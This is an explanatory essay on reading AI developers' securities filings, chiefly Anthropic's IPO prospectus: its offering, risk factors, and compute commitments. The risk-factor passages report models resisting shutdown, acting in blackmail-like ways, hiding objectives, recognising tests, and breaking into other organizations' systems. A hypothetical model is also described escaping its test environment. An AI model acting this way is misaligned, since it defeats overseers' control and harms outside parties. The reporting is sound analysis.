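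Only the company and its banks see how many shares investors want at each price, while the public sees a price range and then the result. On 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Existing holders were selling about 3% of them, and Anthropic would receive the money for the rest. At the middle of the range, the sale would have raised $61 billion. Two days later, Anthropic had raised a third more than that, $81.3 billion, by selling about 980 million shares at $83, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reported that the company had set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors.

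The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day just above $97. If Anthropic had sold at the closing price, it would have raised nearly $14 billion more. According to EconoTimes, the banks also used their option to buy another 147 million shares, worth about $12 billion at the offering price.

### After the first trade

Once a company is listed, its executives must report their trades in its shares within two business days. In *SEC Form 4* (2026), Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, reported exercising options on 830,000 shares on 27 November and selling them the same day for roughly $75 million, at average prices of about $90 and $92. Investors can use such reports to track insiders' trades, but not to learn about the company's models.

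Anthropic's first periodic report will take longer, because the prospectus already covered the third quarter and companies file no 10-Q for the fourth. The next full accounts will come in the annual report for 2026, which is due by 31 March 2027, more than four months after listing, though large companies usually announce their annual results sooner. Until the annual report is filed, shareholders depend mainly on current reports and voluntary announcements.

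SpaceX had to report earlier because of when in the year it listed. On 4 August, in its first 10-Q, it disclosed that it had set aside $354 million for lawsuits it would probably lose, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). It also disclosed spending $18.37 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter, including $15.83 billion in the AI segment, SiliconANGLE reported. Analysts had expected about $13 billion in total.

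The SEC released its letters to SpaceX on 13 July, 31 days after the first trade. In 2025, it took nearly two months to release its letters to the design software company Figma. If Anthropic's registration statement took effect the day before trading, as is usual, the 20 business days end on 17 December, but the SEC could release the letters later.

This delay matters to people who buy in the offering. Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes an investor group that was waiting for the letters to see if SEC staff had asked SpaceX whether xAI was still worth what its accounts showed. When the letters became public, the first buyers had already owned their shares for a month. The National Law Review cites research suggesting that the offering price may not fully reflect the concerns in such letters.

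### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI announced its own draft on 8 June 2026, saying, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." It expected some of its plans to be easier to carry out as a private company, but the draft gave it the option to go public sooner. It has since postponed the offering to 2027, so it will have to replace the accounts in the draft.

So far, waiting to go public has not brought OpenAI money quickly. A private sale needs no SEC review and can close within days once the company and buyers agree on a price, but they have not agreed. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September investors offered to value the company at $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. By December OpenAI had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion and was seeking at most $20 billion, about a quarter of what Anthropic raised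 in its offering. It had secured about $11 billion of this, according to *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026). Radar Digital is a trade site, so its figure is less certain than one from a securities filing would be.

Before Anthropic sold any shares to the public, private investors had nevertheless given it most of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz counted. OpenAI's trouble may therefore come more from its price than from the private market. Altman said in November, as Stan reported, that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's fundraising, unless investors specifically want shares they can easily resell.

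SpaceX took 74 days to go from draft to first trade, and Anthropic took 171. Before that, a company needs months to prepare accounts fit for a prospectus. Listing makes later fundraising faster, because a company that has reported on time for a year can generally use a shorter form and sell more shares within days.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, sees another benefit in listing. She told the Associated Press that it is a "credentializing moment", when "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you". Auditors do check the balance sheet, but Anthropic had to state on the cover of its prospectus that the SEC had neither approved the shares nor "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

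Waiting mainly lets OpenAI keep its information confidential. It can now read Anthropic's quarterly revenue and margins, including the roughly $600 million in revenue that Anthropic gave up between the second and third quarters through price cuts and discounts, while Anthropic can read nothing comparable about OpenAI. People interested in safety also can't read OpenAI's disclosures. A draft registration statement has to include risk factors, so SEC staff should have had OpenAI's own account of the dangers of its business since June, but OpenAI doesn't have to make it public until 15 days before a roadshow, if it holds one.

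## Writing and judging risk factors

The risk factors in a public prospectus show readers how a frontier developer describes the dangers of its own technology. Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, though the rule that required them, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, is only a few hundred words long.

### What Item 105 requires

A company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. It has to group these factors under headings, such as "Risks Related to our Governance Structure" in Anthropic's S-1, and give each factor a subheading that describes the risk. It also has to explain concisely how each risk affects the company or its securities. A developer that warns that its model might help someone make a weapon therefore has to say what that would do to the company, such as bring lawsuits or drive customers away.

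When the SEC last rewrote the item, in 2020, it changed the requirement from the "most significant" factors to "material" factors, as a side-by-side comparison by the law firm Jones Day (2020) shows. The SEC has long discouraged risks that could apply to any company, and a company that includes them must now put them at the end, under a separate heading. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also write a summary of no more than two pages. *Has the Risk Factors Section Become Shorter?* (2021) reports that some securities lawyers wondered whether companies would respond by writing less. Most apparently did not write less, since the number of risk factors per company has kept rising.

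The section must also be in plain English. Pillsbury, another law firm, lists the six principles the SEC expects companies to follow, including short sentences, concrete everyday words and the active voice.

A listed company repeats the risk factors section in each annual report and updates it in quarterly reports if the risks have materially changed. Item 105 does not require the company to estimate how likely each risk is or to rank the risks by importance, though many companies put the worst ones first.

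### Why lawyers make the section longer

Suppose Tallow AI, the invented developer from earlier, forecasts that its revenue will double. Someone then steals its best model, customers leave and shareholders sue over the forecast. If Tallow had warned specifically that a theft could drive customers away, its lawyers could argue that no reasonable investor would have taken the forecast as a promise. American judges call this the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. In 1995 Congress passed a statute that gives similar protection to forecasts accompanied by meaningful cautionary statements. The statute does not cover initial public offerings, so a developer going public has to rely on the judges' doctrine.

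The warning helps only if it concerns the risk that came true. Tallow's lawyers don't know in advance which risk that will be, and leaving it out could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. They therefore have good reason to warn about every risk they can think of, since an unnecessary warning adds only a paragraph.

Boilerplate warnings seem to work fairly well in practice, although in theory courts give them little weight. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021), Cazier, McMullin and Treu found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to fault companies' warnings that were longer and more standardized.

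Atkins, the SEC's chairman, agrees about the cause. In February 2026 he said that companies could concentrate on their more distinctive risks if they did not have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026). Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* describes two remedies he has suggested. One is a shared repository of general hazards, such as natural disasters, which companies could refer to instead of repeating. The other is a safe harbor, which would protect companies from liability for failing to disclose how widely publicized events affect them.

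Investors have objected to new safe harbors. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reported that the New York City Comptroller's Office told the SEC, "Liability drives reliability." The office's argument is strongest for facts that only the company knows. Shareholders already know about earthquakes, so they lose little if a developer leaves out that risk, but they depend on the developer to tell them if its latest model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Neither of Atkins's remedies would obviously excuse a developer from disclosing that. A repository could still do some harm if the SEC classed "AI may be dangerous" as a general hazard and let developers refer to it without describing their own models.

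### Anthropic's 69,800 words

The word count for Anthropic's risk factor section comes from a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words at its offering, and Meta used 15,600. At 250 words a minute, Anthropic's section would take more than four and a half hours to read. It fills about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, so an investor who reads only the two-page summary sees about 2% of it.

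A draft of Anthropic's IPO filing that Reuters saw in September had roughly 80 pages of risk factors and 48 about the business, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX's risk factors took up about 38 pages, although they had to cover rockets and satellites as well as xAI.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, praising the disclosure system for making companies outline their risks "in a very clear way." The length of Anthropic's risk section makes that clarity harder to believe. A better way to judge the section is to separate what Anthropic says may happen from what it says has already happened. The table does this with passages reported by Mills, by Nolan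 (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and by ABC News (2026) in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*.

| Subject | What may happen | What has already happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Anthropic may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives | Nolan |
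| Shutdown and control | Autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale | Models, including Anthropic's, have resisted being shut down and behaved in ways resembling blackmail | Mills, ABC News |
| Break-ins | Models may work too fast for human reviewers to monitor what they do | Four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests | Mills |
| Weapons | Future models should show the same abilities | The most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons | ABC News |
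| Safeguards | People may get around them again | People have got around them | ABC News |
| Insurance | The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe | None reported | Nolan |

The third column is more informative, and the break-ins are its most detailed entry. In one break-in, a model found a password and used it to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. An investor can act on a passage like this, for example by asking whether the company has changed its tests.

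Anthropic was much vaguer about the largest risk, human extinction. The passage begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and continues for 61 words without a full stop. The concerns are that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and run them with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic does not tell investors whether the company itself shares these concerns.

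Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and treated alignment problems as ordinary ones, because it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company. The SEC's plain-English principles, which call for the active voice and short sentences, support his complaint, as do statements Anthropic's leaders have made elsewhere. According to Nolan, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the company's board held anything like that view, the risk would be material under any reading of *Basic*.

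Anthropic's lawyers could answer that Item 105 does not ask for probabilities, that investors already know Amodei's opinion, and that a company need not adopt its chief executive's personal estimate. They could add that few companies, if any, have warned of human extinction in a prospectus. These are reasonable legal answers, but they don't address Mowshowitz's complaint, which is about emphasis. A reader who knew nothing about AI could finish the passage without realizing that the company's chief executive considers the outcome fairly likely.

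His complaint applies less to the passages about testing. Anthropic said that "potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts" significantly limits its ability to assess safety. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks. The company added that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, and that it may discover them only after release, once they have caused a serious incident.

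Anthropic also described how one failure could lead to another. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A misaligned model used inside the company could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the training of later models.

Anthropic described this risk as more immediate in its amendment of 2 November, one week after the first public version. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling more capable models. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and crossing it could trigger further safety requirements, Rijo reported. Unlike most risk factors, this statement refers to a named policy, a defined threshold and a rough date, so outsiders can later check whether the company crossed the threshold.

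Anthropic also warned that an accident at another AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not involved. It said its positions on safety could provoke "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It did not name President Trump or his administration, but Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) took the warning to refer to him.

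This warning has a real dispute behind it. In February, as Nolan reported, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to permit every lawful use of its models, which would have included fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic won most of its case in a district court in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case. Investors can compare the warning with these rulings to judge how likely further trouble is. The filing also treats caution about AI as a business risk, alongside the dangers of AI itself.

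In its September draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it unclear, but did not disclose how much it spent, which is the most obvious gap for anyone trying to judge its priorities. The company had separately reported that in one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. Item 105 did not require it to repeat that figure. Without it, investors who read that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures cannot tell how hard the company is trying to keep up.

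### How other companies describe AI

A simple test for a risk factor is to replace the company's name with a competitor's. If the text is still true, it contains little specific to the company. Anthropic's account of the break-ins passes this test, but its passage on extinction fails because OpenAI or Google could print it unchanged.

Most of what the large technology groups have written about AI fails too. Microsoft warned in its annual report for 2018 that AI algorithms "may be flawed" and that datasets might be insufficient or biased. Alphabet's report for the same year mentioned new ethical, technological and legal challenges from products that use AI. Meta's report for 2024 was longer and listed AI risks including harmful content, misinformation, bias, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Nearly all of these statements would still be true in another company's report.

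Part of the reason is that AI is only one of several businesses at SpaceX, Microsoft and Alphabet, so a single bad test result may not be material to any of them. They also have less to gain than Anthropic from discussing AI's risks at length. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing how seriously it takes safety, so frank warnings support its sales pitch.

Warnings about AI have spread quickly outside the technology industry. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many warnings were generic or gave no details of how the company was reducing the risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed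 a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

New dangers inside the companies can't explain all of such a steep rise. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and a few companies added a paragraph about AI, any lawyer whose client lacked one had to explain why. The number of companies that mention AI risk is therefore a better measure of how fast this disclosure spreads than of the risk itself.

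*The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) examines whether specific warnings help investors, looking at risk factors in general. It measures specificity by the share of words that name particular people, places, organizations, dates or amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risk. The measure is crude, because a list of competitors' names would score higher than a precise description of how a model deceives its testers. Companies that write specifically may also differ in other ways that could explain the results. Still, the results suggest that some people read the section.

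### When "could" hides "has"

A specific warning can still mislead, usually by presenting something as a possibility when it has already occurred. In 1996, a New York judge compared this to warning a fellow hiker about a possible ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

The leading case for technology companies is *In re Alphabet*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2021. In March 2018 Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that for three years had let outside developers see private data from hundreds of thousands of users. Its legal and policy staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the bug would probably draw regulators' attention immediately. Alphabet had already warned in its annual report that privacy problems could damage its reputation. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors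 that its risk factors had not materially changed. A newspaper reported the bug in October, and Alphabet's share price fell.

Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before filing the reports. The court held that this did not make the bug immaterial, because Google's business depends on users' trust and the data had already been exposed for years. A warning that describes a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if the risk has already materialized. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it did not find that Alphabet had committed fraud. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

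An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose one of its models escapes from a test environment in April and an engineer fixes the flaw the same day. In May, the company's lawyers draft the quarterly report and copy last year's warning that a model "could" escape, or write that nothing has changed. The lawyers have never heard of the escape, so nobody intends to deceive anyone. An innocent error like this would not be fraud, which requires intent or recklessness. But if an executive who approved the report knew about the escape, shareholders would have some of the evidence they need for a fraud case.

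In 2023 the Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Facebook*. Facebook had learned in 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to user data could harm its business and reputation. Facebook argued that the warning concerned harm to its business, and that no such harm had yet occurred. The court held that the warning could still mislead because it presented the improper access itself as hypothetical. One judge dissented on this point.

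The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, heard arguments in November 2024 and dismissed the case 16 days later without ruling on it. The Ninth Circuit's rule therefore stands in nine western states, including California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters. Other courts are more lenient. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, wrote in 2015 that reasonable investors were unlikely to infer anything about a company's present condition from a warning about future harm.

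The Ninth Circuit's view seems better suited to AI. Pharmaceutical investors can assume that drugs sometimes have side effects, but few investors know whether AI models actually break out of their test environments, so a statement that a model "could" break out means something very different to them from a statement that one "has."

Lawyers now avoid the legal problem of describing a past event as only a possibility by writing that something "has happened and may happen again". Anthropic, for example, wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". This wording applies equally to one trivial failure and a thousand serious ones, so a reader who sees it has reason to look for the number of failures.

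Between drafts of its filing, Anthropic may have changed a risk factor from what models "could" do to what they have done. According to Reuters, the company wrote in the September draft that its models "could" resist shutdown and behave in ways resembling blackmail. According to Mills, it wrote in the October version that models, including its own, have done so. The two journalists may only have summarized the text differently, and comparing the published drafts would show whether the wording changed.

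### Rewriting a vague warning

The following example shows how much a few facts can improve a risk factor. Last year, Tallow tested its newest model 1,200 times. In three tests the model escaped, and in one of these it copied customer records from a supplier's server. Tallow spent $4 million on the response. A quarter of its revenue comes from customers who may cancel after a security breach, and it has no insurance against that loss. Its lawyers start with this:

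> Our AI models may behave in unexpected ways, which could harm our business.

Any company that uses a chatbot could print that sentence. The first step is to name the event:

> A model could leave the closed environment in which we test it and enter another organization's computers.

Now investors know what to worry about, but not why it matters to Tallow. The second step adds the consequence for the company, as Item 105 requires:

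> A model could leave our closed test environment and enter another organization's computers. Customers who provide a quarter of our revenue could cancel their contracts after a breach, and our insurance does not cover the loss.

Many lawyers would be content with this version, which is concise and particular to Tallow. It is also misleading under *Alphabet*, because the model has already escaped. The third step corrects that:

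> Last year our newest model left its test environment in three of 1,200 tests. In one, it copied customer records from a supplier's server. We closed the gap it used and spent $4 million on the response, but we cannot rule out another escape. Customers who provide a quarter of our revenue could cancel their contracts after a breach, and our insurance does not cover that loss.

The final version has 69 words, eight more than Anthropic's sentence about extinction. The number of tests may be its most useful detail, because three escapes in 1,200 tests would suggest a very different model from three in 12. Tallow will have to revise the text whenever the facts change. Depending on the rules for current reports, it may also have had to announce the escape when it happened.

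Tallow's lawyers would have one serious objection, which is that the supplier or its customers could use an accurate risk factor to prove that Tallow knew its tests were unsafe. Accuracy protects Tallow against investors, who can sue only if the company deceived them, but not against these outsiders. Anthropic raised this problem in its own filing, warning that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation". A developer that expects more legal trouble from injured outsiders than from shareholders therefore has a reason to keep its risk factors vague.

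### Harm to people who own no shares

Even Tallow's final version doesn't mention what happened to the people whose records the model copied. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, sees the same omission in Anthropic's much longer section. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus treats job losses, rogue agents and catastrophes only as possible costs to Anthropic. He reports that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

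He compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor who became less skilled by relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing content. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about harms to the public, building on the report that Delaware law already requires of public benefit corporations.

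He describes the filing accurately, but he is mostly criticizing Item 105, which requires a company to explain how each risk affects it. His examples also show why investors' lawyers would resist a broader section. The Dutch fraud scandal began years before Anthropic existed, and the Kenyan workers were labeling content for OpenAI. Neither belongs in a document about what could reduce the value of Anthropic's shares.

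Chakravorti's better argument is that harm to others eventually becomes a cost to shareholders, because customers who lose money on AI stop buying it and injured people sue. Where that is true, a good risk factor should already cover the harm. But it is only partly true for a very large accident. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion causes $3 trillion of damage and insurers can't cover it, as Anthropic warned might happen. Shareholders aren't personally liable for a company's debts, so they can lose at most the $1 trillion their shares were worth. The other $2 trillion falls on people outside the company, and Item 105 does not require the developer to mention that loss.

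## Reading capital spending and compute commitments

Anthropic spent $482 million on equipment and buildings in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), while SpaceX spent $18.37 billion in the second quarter alone. Anthropic's figure leaves out most of what it spends on computing, because it rents nearly all of its machines and most of that cost counts as a running expense. Computing cost the company about $8.9 billion in the first half, going by the quarterly figures in *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. To see how fast a frontier developer is growing, a reader has to combine figures from several parts of its filings.

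### Where the figures are

Many capital spending and compute commitments appear in companies' accounts. The SEC requires American companies to follow the Financial Accounting Standards Board's standards, which accountants cite by number with the prefix ASC.

| What the reader wants to know | Where to look | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the company has spent on equipment and buildings | Cash flow statement | Regulation S-X; ASC 230 |
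| How much cash it knows it will need | Management's Discussion and Analysis | Regulation S-K, Item 303 |
| What it has promised to buy | Notes to the accounts, under commitments | ASC 440 |
| What it has leased, including leases that have not begun | Notes, under leases | ASC 842 |
| How far it depends on a few customers or suppliers | Notes, business description and risk factors | ASC 275 and 280; Items 101 and 105 |
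| What it buys from its own shareholders | Notes, and a section on related parties | ASC 850; Item 404 |

Item 303 is the most useful for looking ahead. It requires executives to describe the company's material cash needs under contracts and other known obligations, to separate the next 12 months from later years, and to explain where the money will come from. Companies used to list these obligations in a table with fixed time bands. The SEC dropped the table requirement in 2020, so each company now chooses its own layout, which makes developers harder to compare.

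A balance sheet can leave out a great deal of future rent. A company records a lease there only when it can start using the leased asset, and a data center can take years to build. Until then, the company must describe the lease in the notes to its financial statements if the lease creates significant obligations.

A company must report any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, but accounting standards don't require it to name the customer. Item 404 covers deals worth more than $120,000 with insiders, including anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Some of Anthropic's suppliers may fall outside that definition because the holders of its non-voting Class N shares are "primarily strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, the third amendment to its registration statement. Anthropic still described its dealings with the largest of them.

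### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic's first public filing described its main computing contracts but left the total blank, so readers added them up. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a range starting at $542 billion. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the total at up to $750 billion, and Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion.

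The results differ partly because some contracts set a minimum and others a maximum. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic gave only an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for one large order of capacity on Google's AI chips, and left the order out of its table of commitments.

Rijo reported that on 2 November Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion. Eight days later Anthropic raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. However, the payments are spread unevenly over 19 years.

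| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic has enough cash to cover what falls due in the first year. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed its public offering, which raised about $93.5 billion before fees, and a concurrent private sale of shares. EconoTimes had put the planned private sale at $26 billion. The three amounts total about $250 billion, three and a half times what falls due in the first year.

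The commitments through 2030 are harder to cover. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, the company would collect about $288 billion from customers by the end of 2030, which with the $250 billion makes $538 billion. After paying $451.6 billion of commitments, it would have about $87 billion left, or $5 billion a quarter, for salaries and everything else. By this rough count, it could meet its commitments without growing, but with little to spare.

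Anthropic's revenue could also fall, because its customers have committed to spend far less than it has. Kahn reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. As of 30 September, customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, according to Sacra. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That is a sensible rule, but investors have to trust the company's own estimate of the odds.

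How much Anthropic could cancel depends on the contract. The table combines the amended figures Sean reports with the exit terms Zinner describes.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
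| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | For a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their contract on 90 days' notice, which gives Anthropic flexibility but not much security.

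Anthropic said on 2 November that $213.8 billion of its commitments, about 24%, came with a usable right to terminate or with unmet conditions. For example, $34.9 billion of its contract with the data center company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was due by September 2027, so Anthropic is firmly committed to nearly all of the first year's payments.

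The small first-year figure also means that the $213.8 billion can't include much of the SpaceX contract, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. Anyone who subtracts $213.8 billion from the total and treats the rest as unavoidable needs to know how much of the SpaceX contract the total includes.

These contracts may affect safety, although no rule requires Anthropic to explain how. A developer that owes about $70 billion within a year, most of it whether or not it uses the machines, is less able to hold back a model that worries its engineers. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Shareholders can use these figures as a starting point for judging whether the company could afford to delay a model for six months.

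### One contract in two companies' filings

Cloud companies report customers' commitments to future spending as backlog. Amazon's cloud division had a backlog of about $578 billion on 30 September 2026, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion commitment equals about 19% of it. A researcher can therefore check each company's filing against the other's, although a backlog is usually a single total for all customers.

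Amazon had signed leases worth $165 billion that had not yet begun, according to Sean. Some may be for buildings that will house Anthropic's machines, so a researcher who added Amazon's commitments to Anthropic's could count the same capacity twice.

Microsoft's figures are hard to compare because they differ in what they count as capital spending. It told investors that its capital expenditures for July to September 2025 were $34.9 billion, but its cash flow statement showed only $19.4 billion. The larger figure included $11.1 billion of finance leases, which resemble buying on credit. In the same quarter of 2026, capital spending fell short of $50 billion, and Microsoft said that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late. A low figure in one quarter can therefore reflect a supplier's delay rather than a drop in Microsoft's demand for computing.

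Large groups also publish forecasts of their capital spending, though no rule requires them to give a number. In April, Alphabet raised its 2026 forecast to between $180 billion and $190 billion, according to the Miami Herald's *Alphabet plans to raise $80B for AI goals, Berkshire to invest $10B*. Neither this forecast nor Microsoft's total separates spending on the group's own models from spending on the machines it rents to customers.

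SpaceX and Anthropic provide the closest match between two filings. SpaceX disclosed that a "Customer B" provided $5,028 million, or 34.5%, of its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic disclosed that it used $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the same quarter but did not name the supplier. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that the figures agree and cited a Bloomberg report that Customer B is Anthropic. Neither filing confirms this, but it is very likely, because Anthropic has added to the $15 billion a year that SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus.

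Some suppliers name a developer in one filing but not in another. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, named Anthropic in April when it announced a deal for 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity. In a June filing about financing the equipment, it referred only to "a customer", according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. The April filing also gave no dollar amounts, James notes in *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. Analysts at the bank Mizuho had estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027.

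### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it and buy its models. Critics call such arrangements circular. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money renting the cloud company's machines. The cloud company reports $5 billion of revenue and the developer reports $5 billion of costs. Both sets of accounts are correct, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything.

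The cloud company may also report a profit on its shares in Tallow if they rise in value. Amazon's third-quarter 2025 results, for example, included a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its investment in Anthropic.

Anthropic's deals partly fit this pattern. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Amazon about $5 billion, under agreements from the spring of 2026. Google may provide up to $20 billion more, depending partly on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon may provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can collect by deducting the money from what it owes Anthropic under other contracts, so some of the repayment might never appear as cash.

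Broadcom's arrangement is more directly circular, because Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and will lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent. The loans carry 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Outside lenders also finance compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a separate company, AI XPV Platform, that buys racks of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Investors led by funds from the asset manager Apollo have committed to lend it $34.5 billion. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Anthropic's rent repays them. Because Broadcom backs the arrangement, its shareholders bear some of the risk that Anthropic can't pay, so they need to read Anthropic's accounts as well as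 Broadcom's.

Anthropic's suppliers are not yet paying most of its bills, which would be the most worrying form of circular dealing. Sacra reports that in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and computing costs of $18.8 billion. Its five largest customers together provided about 25% of revenue, so Google, Amazon and Microsoft can't have provided more than that as customers, though this may not count what other businesses buy through the three companies' clouds. Suppliers could also come to pay a larger share, since much of their financing is for machines that have yet to arrive.

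OpenAI seems to have depended more on one partner. In 2025 it had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, according to accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, an OpenAI shareholder, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### How long a server lasts

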